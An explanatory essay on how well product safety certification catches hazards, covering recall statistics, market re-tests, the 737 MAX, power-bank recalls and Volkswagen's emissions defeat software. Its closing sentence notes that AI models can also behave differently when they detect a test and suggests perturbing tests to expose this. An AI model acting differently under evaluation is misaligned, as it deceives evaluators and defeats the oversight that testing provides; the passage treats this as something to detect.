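Even a perfect cohort study cannot measure an assessor's miss rate, which is the share of hazardous applications that the assessor approves. In the hypothetical example below, two assessors each receive 1,000 applications and approve every harmless product.

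| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous applications | 200 | 60 |
| Hazardous applications stopped | 150 | 10 |
| Hazardous products passed | 50 | 50 |
| Products approved in total | 850 | 990 |
| Products later recalled | 40 | 40 |
| **Recall rate** | **4.7%** | **4.0%** |
| **Miss rate** | **25%** | **83%** |

Assessor B has the lower recall rate but misses five out of six hazards. The two assessors differ in how many hazardous applications they stopped, 150 for A and 10 for B, and recall records do not contain these numbers.

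The FDA publishes some information on failed applications. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer et al., 2012) reports that the agency cleared 90% of 510(k) submissions between 2003 and 2007 and approved 78% of original premarket applications. But an application can fail because of missing paperwork or an unsuitable predicate, so a failure does not necessarily mean reviewers found a hazard.

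A rough calculation shows that the same FDA records can support very different estimates of the miss rate, meaning the share of hazardous devices that are cleared. Of 1,000 submissions, the FDA would clear about 900 and reject 100. If 11% of the cleared devices later have a recall, that makes 99. A harsh critic could count all 99 as misses and assume that only 10 of the 100 rejected devices were hazardous, which gives a miss rate of 91% (99 out of 109). A defender could count only class I recalls, about 8 devices, and assume that all 100 rejected devices were hazardous, which gives a miss rate of 7% (8 out of 108). Neither estimate includes hazards that nobody has discovered.

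A regulator could narrow this range by recording, for each refused or withdrawn application, whether reviewers found a hazard and how serious it was. It would also have to record which applications it approved only after the maker fixed a fault, because otherwise products that the review made safe would look like products that were safe from the start.

### What certification prevents

Even that log would not record much of the good that certification does. A kettle maker that knows the laboratory will boil its kettle dry has a strong reason to fix a faulty switch before sending the kettle in. Suppose makers had 200 hazardous designs for Assessor B and corrected 140 of them because they expected those designs to fail. B then received the remaining 60 and stopped 10. Its miss rate is still 83%, but only 50 of the original 200 hazards reached the market, the same as with Assessor A. The hazards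 left for B may also have been the hardest to find, since makers had already fixed the obvious ones. An assessment with a high miss rate can therefore still prevent a lot of harm, but nobody can work out how much from recall data.

Hall (2011), a law professor, defended clearance more directly in testimony to the US Senate, *A Delicate Balance*. Hall found 89 relevant class I recalls of cleared devices from 2005 to 2009, against an average of 19,873 submissions in five years. By this measure, about 99.55% of submissions led to no class I recall. Only 43 of the recalls had a cause that a review before sale could have caught even in theory, so Hall concluded that changing the review could affect at most 0.22% of submissions.

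That ceiling is too low because it leaves out class II recalls, such as that of DePuy's hip implant, and all hazards that never led to a recall. The study also divided recalls by average submissions instead of following a cohort, as Hall acknowledged. Hall disclosed advising a coalition of companies with an interest in 510(k) clearance and running a small device company, and a private foundation paid for the research. These ties are a reason to check the assumptions, but the finding that few cleared devices have a class I recall agrees with the 0.9% that Dubin and colleagues later estimated over nine years.

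Hall also argued that reviewers were not to blame for about 55% of class I recalls, because these came from problems that arose after approval, mostly manufacturing errors. In contrast, Mooghali and colleagues traced 71.7% of recalls to causes before approval and only 10.6% to causes after it. The two studies looked at different devices and recall classes, and they also seem to have classified causes differently. Hall counted every manufacturing error as a problem that arose after approval. In the newer study, faults in controlling the production process accounted for 18.6% of recalls, more than the 10.6% attributed to causes after approval, so at least some of these faults must have been counted in another category. Even when a cause existed before approval, reviewers could not necessarily have found it, since a weld that is weak by design, for example, may still hold for three years.

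A recall can also show that the wider system is working. Maisel notes that makers sometimes recall a device when the chance of a malfunction is below 1%. A country where makers report faults promptly and act on small risks will have more recalls than one where they wait for injuries, even if its products are safer. GAO found that the FDA uses trends in recalls to decide which factories to inspect, so one maker's recall may lead inspectors to a similar fault elsewhere.

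The speed of the response also matters. In 2022 the FDA warned hospitals about reports that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway. The manufacturer issued a safety notice two days later, and the FDA classified the recall as class I. The manufacturer did not tell customers to stop using the tubes until July 2024, after 77 complaints that included brain injuries and deaths. Surveillance had detected the danger and the recall was on record, but hospitals could keep using the tubes for two years under revised instructions.

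## Re-testing certified products

The FDA learned about the breathing tubes from reports of harm. An authority can find some faults earlier by buying certified products in shops and testing them against the standard the original assessor used. A product that fails is probably a wrong pass, even if it has not yet hurt anyone, and the authority does not have to wait for the maker to admit a fault. The authority can also calculate a failure rate, because it knows how many products it bought. This is not the miss rate, because shops do not stock the products the assessor rejected.

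Re-testing units bought from a shop also avoids a weakness of the original test. IFIA (2018), a trade federation of testing and certification companies, told US officials that a laboratory hired only to run tests cannot know whether the maker has sent it "golden samples", meaning units picked or built to pass.

A re-test cannot find gaps in the requirements, because the second laboratory applies the same requirements as the first. That is how the portable gas cooker could pass its re-test after it had injured people. In a 2024 EU campaign, all 22 high chairs that underwent chemical tests passed, but three of them would fail the stricter limits in a later amendment to the standard.

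Testers have to go beyond a standard to find the hazards it misses. The United States, Canada and Mexico did this when they tested phone and laptop chargers after reports of burns, fires and electric shocks. According to Health Canada's *Consensus paper*, they added tests such as measuring the voltage a charger delivers under load, because too high a voltage can make a phone's lithium battery catch fire. They also repeated the insulation test after squeezing and pulling the charger. The three governments concluded that existing standards did not address some of the hazards.

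### The Dutch fireworks investigation

Most re-tests concern goods that the makers themselves declared safe. Fireworks are different, because EU law requires a notified body to take part in their assessment.

The Dutch Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT) tests consumer fireworks every year, and on average 75% fail despite their CE marks. About a quarter of the failures, or nearly one in five of all the fireworks tested, are so risky that ILT takes them off the market. ILT's *Signal report; CE marking of consumer fireworks is not functioning* describes the inspectorate's attempt to find out how such products get a CE mark.

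The investigators selected 71 batches that ILT had rejected in 2018 and 2020, 23 of them fountains and 48 of them batteries of single-shot tubes. They focused on fireworks from China, which supplies 95% of the Dutch market. They asked the makers and importers for all the documents on each batch and compared these with ILT's results.

Each of the 71 batches had a test report from a Chinese laboratory approving it. Six of the reports listed a total of 13 deviations from the requirements, all small enough to be acceptable. The Netherlands Forensic Institute tested the same batches for ILT and found 195 deviations, an average of 2.7 per batch, which led ILT to reject every batch.

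A batch normally reached the Dutch market only if it had passed in China, and it entered the study only if it had failed in the Netherlands. Even excellent laboratories would have been wrong on all 71 batches chosen this way, so the 71 wrong results don't measure the Chinese laboratories' error rate. The comparison of 195 deviations with 13 has a similar bias. If both sides sometimes make mistakes, a sample of only the batches that the Dutch side rejected will include its false alarms and leave out the faults it missed. A fair comparison would also need batches that passed the Dutch tests and batches that failed the Chinese ones.

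The investigation rules out a lack of testing as the reason these fireworks reached the shops. Borderline measurements are also an unlikely cause. If the products had been close to the limits, the first laboratories would probably have recorded many small deviations, but 65 of the 71 reports recorded none.

That leaves four main explanations:

- **Poor laboratories.** ILT doubts the quality of the testing. Notified bodies have most of it done in China and seem to know too little about the laboratories, and one laboratory's name was missing from its report.
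- **Unrepresentative samples.** Workers make fireworks largely by hand, so units in a batch can vary, and a maker could send only the best. Under module E, the notified body approves the factory's quality system and does not test the fireworks themselves, which ILT says leaves too much room for error.
- **Damp.** Gunpowder and cardboard tubes absorb moisture, and containers can get wet at sea. If this caused the failures, the laboratory may have been right on the day of the test, and the case is a later change.
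- **Modified products.** Some makers had altered a firework without applying for a new certificate. This is also a later change.

Known modifications can explain only a few of the failures. Seven batches had problems with their type certificates, and in some of these cases someone had wrongly implied that a certificate existed. Damp could make a firework light late, but it could not cause the factory to put in too much powder. Sorting the 195 deviations by whether moisture could have caused them would show how much damp matters. Poor laboratories and unrepresentative samples are more likely to be the main causes, though ILT's evidence is not enough to distinguish them from each other or from deliberately false reports.

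An experiment could help show whether the original laboratory, the maker's samples or transport caused the failures. An inspector would pick units at random in the factory, send some to the original laboratory and some to the Dutch one, and ship the rest to the Netherlands for testing on arrival. If the original laboratory passed its units and the Dutch one failed its own, the original laboratory would be the likely problem. If both laboratories failed their units, the maker had probably been sending the original laboratory better samples. If units failed only after the voyage, the cause would be transport.

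### The EU's coordinated tests

Each year, market surveillance authorities from across Europe agree on a few types of product, buy samples in their own countries and send them to accredited laboratories. The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* covers 656 products. The authorities also checked warnings, markings and instructions, so the table shows both laboratory failures and total failures.

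| Product | Tested | Failed in the laboratory | Failed in all, including labelling | CE declaration for the features tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting chains | 87 | 42 (48%) | 48 (55%) | Maker's own |
| Mini electric heaters | 80 | 43 (54%) | 50 (62%) | Maker's own |
| Slime toys | 180 | 47 (26%) | 71 (39%) | Usually maker's own |
| Toy bicycles | 21 | 14 (67%) | 21 (100%) | Usually maker's own |
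| Children's bicycles | 26 | 26 (100%) | 26 (100%) | None required |
| High chairs | 60 | 24 (40%) | 50 (83%) | None required |
| Baby soothers | 81 | 20 (25%) | 25 (31%) | None required |
| Soother holders | 64 | 46 (72%) | 46 (72%) | Only if also a toy |
| Disposable e-cigarettes | 57 | 18 (32%) | 38 (67%) | None required |

Only the first four rows are mainly evidence about CE marking. In those rows, 146 of 368 products (40%) failed laboratory tests. For toys, we can say only "usually" without seeing the papers. According to guidance from the industry association TIE (2022), a toy needs third-party certification if, for example, no harmonised standard covers all its hazards or the maker has not fully applied the standard.

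The Commission's total of 287 products that failed the tests is slightly too high. The results by product add up to 280, and the other seven seem to be toy bicycles that passed the mechanical tests and failed only on labelling.

A laboratory failure may also be minor. Of the 42 lighting chains that failed, 29 had wiring faults, but the authorities rated only nine chains a serious risk. The 100% failure rate for children's bicycles also needs checking, because the laboratory used a 2023 edition of the standard and some of the bicycles may have been designed to an earlier one. A re-test can show that a product was wrongly passed only if it uses the requirements that applied when the product was first assessed.

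In a separate campaign, the European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026) reports that 71 of 88 toys (81%) failed laboratory tests, labelling checks or both. In the laboratory, 53 failed, and 61 had faults in their warnings, markings or instructions, so 43 failed on both counts, 10 only in the laboratory and 18 only on labelling. The laboratory measured radio interference, which can disrupt navigation and safety services, so these results do not show whether the toys could choke or burn a child. The Commission's breakdown by type of toy adds up to 69 laboratory failures instead of 53, so it cannot be used to tell which types did worst in the laboratory.

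Repeating a campaign can reveal a trend. The slime test followed up one from 2019, when 22% of liquid or sticky slimes released too much boron. In 2024, 37% failed. Among drier, more pliable slimes, the failure rate fell from 15% to 2%. These differences reflect changes in the market only if inspectors chose slimes in much the same way both times.

### Correcting for how inspectors choose products

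Inspectors tend to buy products they suspect, and the Commission warns that its 2024 results do not give a statistically robust picture of the market. An analyst can correct for this bias by estimating how much more likely inspectors are to choose products that fail.

Suppose a faulty lighting chain is five times as likely to be picked as a sound one. Each sound chain in the sample then represents five times as many chains on the market as each faulty one. The sample had 42 faulty chains and 45 sound ones, so the 45 count as 225. The estimated failure rate in the market is 42 ÷ (42 + 225), or about 16%, instead of 48%. In general, if *s* is the failure rate in the sample and failing products are *k* times as likely to be picked, then

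market failure rate = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

Chance also affects the estimate because the sample has only 87 chains. The 95% confidence interval for the sample rate is about 38% to 59%. Applying the formula to both ends with *k* = 5 gives a range of 11% to 22% for the market.

| How many times likelier a failing chain is to be picked (*k*) | Estimated market failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
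|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 48% | 38–59% |
| 2 | 32% | 24–41% |
| 3.4 | 22% | 15–29% |
| 5 | 16% | 11–22% |
| 10 | 9% | 6–12% |

Each interval accounts only for chance and assumes that its value of *k* is correct. Since nobody has measured *k* for lighting chains, the real uncertainty is much wider than any single row shows. The result is also a share of models, so if the faulty models are cheap and sell well, the share of faulty chains in people's homes will be higher.

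British data offer a rough check on *k*. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) pays for tests of products that local inspectors choose, often because of safety concerns. The *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* reports that 464 of 583 products (80%) failed in 2024–25, and that the rate has been between 76% and 86% every year since 2020. OPSS also tested 700 popular products, bought between October 2021 and March 2022 whether or not they were suspected of being unsafe, and 340 (49%) failed, according to *Product Safety* (2023).

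In 2021–22, the products inspectors chose had 457 failures and 141 passes, or 3.2 failures for every pass. The basket had 0.94 failures for every pass. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a *k* of about 3.4, so the assumed value of 5 is plausible but perhaps high. The estimate is crude, because the two programmes tested different mixes of products and both counted labelling faults. OPSS warns that its basket cannot give a national rate, because it contains popular products rather than a random sample. If popular products are safer than average, the true *k* is lower than 3.4.

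The basket also shows that a headline failure rate can overstate danger, since only 81 of the 700 products (12%) had faults that could cause harm. Button batteries may account for about half of these, because 43 of the 50 tested failed child-resistance requirements for packaging. But those requirements came from a voluntary specification, so the failures do not show that anyone had wrongly certified the batteries.

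### Self-declared and third-party-certified products

Outside certification might catch more of the many faulty products that makers' own declarations let through. A survey by IFIA, which represents the testing industry, seems to support this. It covered small household appliances in Europe and the United States from 2014 to 2016, and found safety-critical failures in 17% of self-declared products but in less than 1% of those with third-party certification.

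IFIA has a commercial interest in this result because its members sell third-party certification. It cited the figures in a letter asking US officials not to present self-declaration as the more trade-friendly method. Differences in brands, retailers or liability law could also explain part of the gap, because the self-declared appliances came mostly from Europe and the certified ones mostly from the United States. A fairer study would compare similar appliances sold at similar prices in the same shops.

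The industry's next study had no certified products for comparison, so it could not settle the matter. In 2022 TIC Council, the association formed when IFIA merged with another industry body, bought 120 self-declared electrical products in seven EU countries. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) reports that 85 failed and that 28 of these (23% of the 120) had dangerous faults. The laboratory that tested them had no ties to the Council, but the Council's members chose the samples. Nemko, itself a testing company, calls the selection random. In Intertek's *15% increase in unsafe CE-marked products on the EU market since 2017* (2023), an executive of another testing company recalls buying 20 of the products in four Stockholm shops.

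Intertek also stresses that the rate of dangerous failures rose from 17% in the previous survey to 23%. The newer survey covered 120 products, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 32%, so the increase could be due to chance.

Government tests of chargers support the same conclusion as the industry's comparison but have a similar limitation. Health Canada reports that every uncertified USB charger in the sample failed several tests, and that chargers with only a CE mark did as badly as those with no mark. The three governments involved deliberately focused on uncertified chargers because these caused more of the reported incidents, and the paper gives no pass rate for certified USB chargers.

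The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, looked for better evidence when the European Commission asked it to accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity for electrical equipment. In the Federal Register's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), OSHA said that nobody had supplied valid statistics on how well such declarations protect workers. It kept requiring third-party approval because US law demands a high degree of protection, but said it was not calling the European system deficient.

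Gas appliances give a further hint, since they need a certificate from a notified body. The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports that 31 of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers (42%) had performance failures, and another 23 failed only on documents or markings. The performance failure rate is not much lower than the 48% for self-declared lighting chains, but serious dangers may be rarer among gas appliances. Authorities had rated five of them a high or serious risk, with some assessments unfinished, compared with ten of the 87 lighting chains. These numbers are small, the products are very different, and the Commission does not say which appliances had a valid certificate. Some may have lacked one, as the portable gas cooker did. If authorities published the certificate details with each test result, researchers could compare the failure rates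 of notified bodies directly.

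## Sorting the missed hazards by kind

Re-tests show how often products break a standard, but a product can meet every standard and still be dangerous. The largest record that separates the two problems covers American vehicles, tyres, child seats and other vehicle equipment. US law gives two grounds for recalling them, non-compliance with a federal safety standard and a safety defect. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls* defines a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a whole group of products of the same design or manufacture. The definition covers a steering part that breaks suddenly but excludes rust on a body panel.

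NHTSA (2026) counts 16,931 recalls from 2005 to 2025. Of these, 13,800 (82%) were for safety defects and 3,131 (18%) for non-compliance. Defect recalls were also larger, averaging about 48,000 items compared with about 20,000 for non-compliance recalls, so they made up 91% of the 732 million items affected. An earlier edition, NHTSA (2023), gives the same 82% for 2002 to 2022, though most of the years overlap.

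Non-compliance accounted for 27% of recalls in 2025, the highest share in the 21 years. The share rose that year because defect recalls fell from 800 to 727, while non-compliance recalls hardly changed, going from 273 to 270. Non-compliance recalls had jumped from 208 in 2023 to 273 in 2024.

### What the split can and cannot show

Both groups of recalls mix different kinds of missed hazard, so the figures don't show 18% wrong passes and 82% gaps in the requirements. Some defect recalls probably hide a breach of a standard, because a maker that finds a dangerous brake hose must report the defect but does not have to re-test the car against every federal standard. Other defect recalls have nothing to do with the requirements. If a worker leaves a bolt loose in 500 cars, those cars are defective even though the design was sound. Non-compliance recalls can also come from later changes, such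 as when a supplier's new part pushes a car below the standard long after the maker certified the first ones.

The record also does not measure how well outside assessors perform. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, so a non-compliance recall means the maker's own certificate was wrong, at least for the recalled vehicles. The agency looks for breaches through random tests and inspections, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, and it will miss some.

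The split puts a rough limit on what better checking could achieve. Judging by the grounds makers gave for their recalls, a perfect check of every product against every federal standard before sale would have prevented at most 18% of them, plus any filed as defects where the product also breached a standard.

The limit varies by product.

| Product | Recalls, 2005–2025 | For non-compliance | Influenced by NHTSA | Influenced recalls' share of items |
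|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 14,968 | 2,629 (18%) | 1,944 (13%) | 39% |
| Other equipment | 1,628 | 351 (22%) | 307 (19%) | 62% |
| Tyres | 248 | 111 (45%) | 19 (8%) | 14% |
| Child seats | 95 | 48 (51%) | 32 (34%) | 67% |

The rows add up to eight more than the overall total, apparently because a few non-compliance recalls are counted under two products. The high shares for tyres and child seats make sense, since a standard can cover most of what a child seat does, whereas a car has thousands of parts that no federal standard covers. Whether the 82% applies to another product therefore depends on how much of that product its standard covers, and a kettle may be closer to a child seat than to a car in this respect.

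### Who found the problem

Makers start most recalls before NHTSA gets involved. The agency counts a recall as "influenced" when it follows one of its investigations. The 2,301 influenced recalls made up 14% of the total but covered 44% of the items affected. They averaged about 141,000 items each, compared with about 28,000 for other recalls.

This does not prove that makers overlook or resist the largest hazards. NHTSA opens an investigation when complaints suggest a trend, after allowing for how many of the products are in use and for how long. A trend is easier to spot in a model that has sold in large numbers, so investigations may lead to large recalls for that reason alone. The influenced share of items also falls from 44% to 38% when two exceptional years, 2015 and 2016, are left out. The classification can change afterwards as well. NHTSA's 2023 edition had 28 influenced recalls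 for 2022, and the 2026 edition has 33.

Even so, an analyst should find out whether anyone outside the companies investigates. In a country with no active investigator, the number of recalls might look almost normal even though many of the largest were missing.

Investigations of individual cases, unlike NHTSA's totals, explain why an assessment would have missed each hazard. Six kinds of missed hazard come up repeatedly. The kinds overlap, so a coder may need to give one case two labels. Deliberate cheating can look like any of the six.

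### No requirement covers the hazard

Committees write standards with known designs and accidents in mind. When a new design brings a new hazard, the standard may have no clause that tests for it. The standard for the Dutch portable gas cooker, for example, did not cover the use of large pans.

An assessor could have found the hazard by asking how a cooker with the gas cylinder beside the burner differed from earlier cookers, and which accidents the old layout had prevented. If no one asks, the first evidence is an injury. In the records, a product with this kind of hazard tends to pass its re-test, and the standard changes afterwards. Similar products from other makers may hurt people in the same way.

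### The test does not resemble real use

In other cases a requirement exists and the product passes the test for it, but the test leaves out something that happens in use. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the plane's MCAS software.

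The MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS corrected this by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. It acted when either of two sensors indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. It classed the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four grades, and the grade determined how much protection the design needed. Pilots checked the grade in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. They could feel the control column get heavier and see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots repeated the simulator test and the grade stayed the same.

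Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the false sensor reading that caused it in the accidents. The false reading also set off alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning that shakes the control column. The tests included none of these warnings. Boeing also assumed, in line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it immediately.

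On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of a Lion Air MAX more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the flight. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they countered only in part. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they switched off power to the stabiliser trim and landed safely. A crew could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but Boeing had counted on every crew doing so immediately.

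Nine days after the crash, the FAA required a flight manual revision that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches off. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed four months later, killing 157 people. The flight data suggest that its crew used the switches while the aircraft was still out of trim and later turned the power back on. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the pilots in both accidents had responded differently than Boeing and the FAA expected.

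This case is hard to classify. Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance, which suggests a gap in the requirements. But US rules also said that crews must be able to understand alerts even when several occur at once, which suggests a wrong pass. "Gap" seems the better label, because the guidance gave makers no clear direction on how to allow for multiple alerts. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already identified this weakness in 2002, when it concluded that no methods existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

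The NTSB also recommended that makers recheck the same assumptions in other airliners. A flawed test method can affect every product that has passed it, so an analyst who finds one missed hazard should look for others in products approved the same way.

### The harm takes years to appear

Most approval tests finish long before a product wears out. In Takata's air-bag inflators, years of heat and humidity degraded the propellant until it could burn too violently and burst the housing, throwing metal fragments at the car's occupants. A crash test on a new car uses a new inflator, so it would miss this hazard. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant is in the same category because its surfaces shed metal particles as they wear.

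NHTSA explains that some faults appear only as vehicles age, and that it bases its investigations on the resulting complaints from owners. This may be another reason influenced recalls are so large. If a fault takes eight years to appear, the maker may have sold eight years' worth of cars by then.

A long delay before harm does not prove that ageing caused it. In June 2025 Anker, a Chinese maker of phone chargers, recalled its PowerCore 10000 power bank, a portable battery for charging phones, in the United States. According to KrASIA's *Anker’s power bank recall puts its lifecycle compliance to the test*, Anker had made the units between January 2016 and October 2019 and had received 19 reports of fires and explosions. The units were between five and nine years old at the time of the recall. The batteries might have deteriorated with age, but a small, constant risk would also take years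 to produce 19 reports.

An analyst can tell these explanations apart by dividing the incidents at each age by the number of units still in use at that age. If the rate rises with age, ageing is the likely cause. If it stays flat, the harm was probably just rare.

### The harm is too rare for the sample

CPSC's *More than One Million Anker Power Banks Recalled* (2025), a notice from the US consumer product regulator, lists about 1,158,000 PowerCore 10000 units. That is about one reported incident per 61,000 units. CPSC's *Anker Power Banks Recalled Due to Fire and Burn Hazards* (2025) describes a second recall, in September, of about 481,000 units with 33 reports, or one per 14,600.

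If each unit has a probability *p* of failing and a laboratory tests *n* units, then

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the September recall, *p* is 33 ÷ 481,000. A laboratory testing 100 units would have about a 0.7% chance of seeing a failure. For a 95% chance, it would need to test about 44,000 units, or about 183,000 in the case of the PowerCore 10000. Owners do not report every fire, so *p* is probably higher. But even if the September recall involved ten times as many incidents as were reported, the laboratory would need to test about 4,400 units for a 95% chance.

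The calculation also overstates the laboratory's chance of seeing a failure, because it assumes that failures which took years of charging, dropping and overheating would happen during a short test. Even if 100 units pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), or about 14,000 of 481,000 power banks.

Laboratories can avoid this problem by provoking the failure. In a nail penetration test, a technician drives a nail through a battery cell to cause an internal short circuit. The test shows whether a short circuit leads to a fire, though not how often short circuits happen in use, and it needs only a few cells. According to SMM's *New Adjustments to China Compulsory Certification (CCC) Implementation Rules* (2026), China's new mandatory standard for power banks includes this test and a thermal abuse test.

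### A part changes after approval

A type certificate is useful only if the factory keeps making what the assessor examined. China's 2025 power-bank recalls show what can happen when a supplier changes a part.

Power banks sold in China need China Compulsory Certification (3C). *Major Chinese Maker of Power Bank Cells Halts Output* (Xiao, 2025) reports that the 3C certification of Apex Wuxi, a large maker of battery cells, was suspended on 10 June 2025. A manufacturer working for Apex had improperly altered the separator, the thin film that keeps a cell's electrodes apart. If the separator fails, the cell can short-circuit and catch fire. According to TechNode's *Over one million power banks recalled in China over safety issues* (2025), Apex had outsourced production to a factory in Jiangxi province, which reportedly made the change without approval.

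Because Apex supplied several brands, the problem spread quickly. Romoss recalled about 490,000 power banks on 16 June and Anker about 710,000 four days later. Xiaomi recalled another 146,891, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anker Halts Sales of Two Power Bank Models Over Labeling Rules* (2026). When several brands recall particular batches for the same reason, a shared supplier has probably changed something.

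The cause is less certain than most reports suggest. Anker blamed an unapproved change of material, but SMM's *74 3C certificates of Amprius were suspended or revoked* (2025), which calls Apex "Amprius", reports that China's market regulator blamed metal particles that got into the cells during manufacture. That would be a production fault rather than a change of material. Both problems may have occurred, and testing a good specimen before approval would have caught neither.

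It is also unclear who discovered the problem. Anker credits its own component audits and supplier testing, but its recall came ten days after Apex's certification was suspended. Several Beijing universities had also told students to stop using Romoss power banks after reports of explosions (Jiang, *Anker, Romoss recall over 1.2 million power banks amid fire risks*).

We also can't count all the recalled units as certified products that failed. China made 3C certification compulsory for power banks on 1 August 2024. According to *Global Power Bank Safety Scare Sparks Massive Recalls* (zhangxinyue, 2025), the recalled Romoss units date from June 2023 to July 2024. Romoss may therefore have sold some of them legally without a certificate. A coder would need the certificate for each model and its date.

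Chinese authorities responded by changing both the sampling and the standard. China Quality Certification Centre's *Notice on the Update of Implementation Rules and Specifications* (2025) announced that from 15 August 2025 the centre or its laboratories would collect test samples at the production site, instead of having makers send in their own. The new rules also require a factory inspection before certification, samples from production afterwards, and video of the sampling and testing. The wider standard, which includes the nail penetration test, becomes compulsory only in April 2027, nearly two years after the recalls.

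Production sampling works best when inspectors open the product. *113 年度「行動電源」市場購樣檢測結果彙整表* lists the results for power banks that BSMI, Taiwan's product regulator, bought in shops in 2024. Inspectors compared the important components with those in the approved technical file. The circuit board of a Samsung power bank did not match, although its basic design was unchanged, and the unit still passed its tests for capacity, mechanical strength, temperature rise and fault conditions. The change may well have been harmless, but those tests alone would not have revealed it, and they could also miss a weaker separator.

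A suspended certificate doesn't always mean a product is dangerous. When two newer Anker models had their certificates suspended in November 2026, the company attributed it to the codes printed on the casing. ChinaTechNews quotes an industry insider as saying that makers must request a temporary suspension when they revise a label. Another brand, Pisen, however, recalled 11,860 power banks after a suspension in September over design margins and manufacturing deviations that could cause overheating. Using suspensions to count dangerous products therefore requires checking the reason for each one.

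### Safe parts interact dangerously

Assessors often examine a complex product one system at a time, and each system can pass while the combination remains dangerous. The 737 MAX is also an example. The sensor was faulty, but the systems using its reading worked as designed. MCAS lowered the nose, the stall warning shook the control column, and other alerts warned that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Together they made it harder for the crew to work out what to do first.

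The NTSB compares this with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators found that the succession of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the problem quickly or find the right procedure. FAA researchers had warned in 1996 that secondary alerts could make the original failure hard to identify.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. A product with 20 systems has 190 pairs, not counting groups of three or more. It is more manageable to introduce one fault at a time, such as a false sensor reading, and let every connected system respond while an ordinary user tries to handle the problem. If Boeing had tested MCAS this way, the simulator would have included the alerts that its tests left out.

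The other part of an interaction can come from outside the product. A portable cooker and a large pan were each safe enough alone, so the cooker case could also be labelled "interaction".

### Which check fits which hazard

The records usually contain only clues to the kind of miss. Monitoring in use can eventually reveal all six kinds, but only after people have been exposed to the hazard. The table therefore lists an earlier check wherever one has a reasonable chance of working.

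| Kind of missed hazard | Clues in the records | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement covers it | The product passes a re-test, and the standard changes later | A wider standard |
| Test unlike real use | The accidents share a condition that the test left out | A better test, under realistic conditions and with ordinary users |
| Harm takes years | Incidents per unit in use rise with age, and the recall covers many production years | Monitoring in use, or a better test that speeds up ageing |
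| Harm too rare for the sample | There are few reports among many units, and the rate does not rise with age | Monitoring in use, or a better test that provokes the failure |
| Part changed after approval | The recall covers particular batches, or several brands that share a supplier | Production sampling, comparing parts with the approved file |
| Safe parts interact | Each part passes its own test, and one fault sets off several systems | A better test of the whole product, introducing one fault at a time |

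## Checking for cheating and for assessors who pass what they should fail

The clues in the table above can mislead a coder if someone cheated. If a car's software detects a laboratory test and cleans up the exhaust until the test ends, the car will pass every re-test in that laboratory, and a coder may wrongly conclude that the requirements had a gap. If a maker secretly swaps an ingredient after approval, the case looks like an innocent change of parts.

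Three problems need different checks. A product may behave differently in a test than in normal use, so even an honest assessor gets unrepresentative results. A maker may mislead the assessor by hiding materials or withholding results. Or the assessor may have a reason to be lenient, usually because the maker chooses and pays them. More than one of these problems can affect the same certificate, as happened with the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London.

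### Volkswagen's emissions software

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify the exhaust emissions of American cars, but not their safety, before sale. In the laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen installed software in some diesel cars that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. According to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015), the allegations covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

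The EPA's notice of violation listed the signals the software used, including steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. During a test on rollers, a car follows a published speed pattern while its steering wheel hardly moves, a combination that software can easily recognise.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the gap in 2014. They fitted measuring equipment to the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that emissions were high both in older cars and in newer ones with a different exhaust treatment system, which made a single faulty part an unlikely cause. The EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration intended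 to run only during certification tests.

The figure of 40 times the limit is a maximum, and a large gap does not prove cheating. A car without cheating software can also pollute more on a steep hill than in a gentle laboratory test. Volkswagen admitted cheating, but without an admission, a tester could change something that should not affect the engine, such as turning the steering wheel while the car is on the rollers. If emissions jump, the software is probably responding to signs of a test. The same check is useful for AI models, which can also behave differently when they detect a test.

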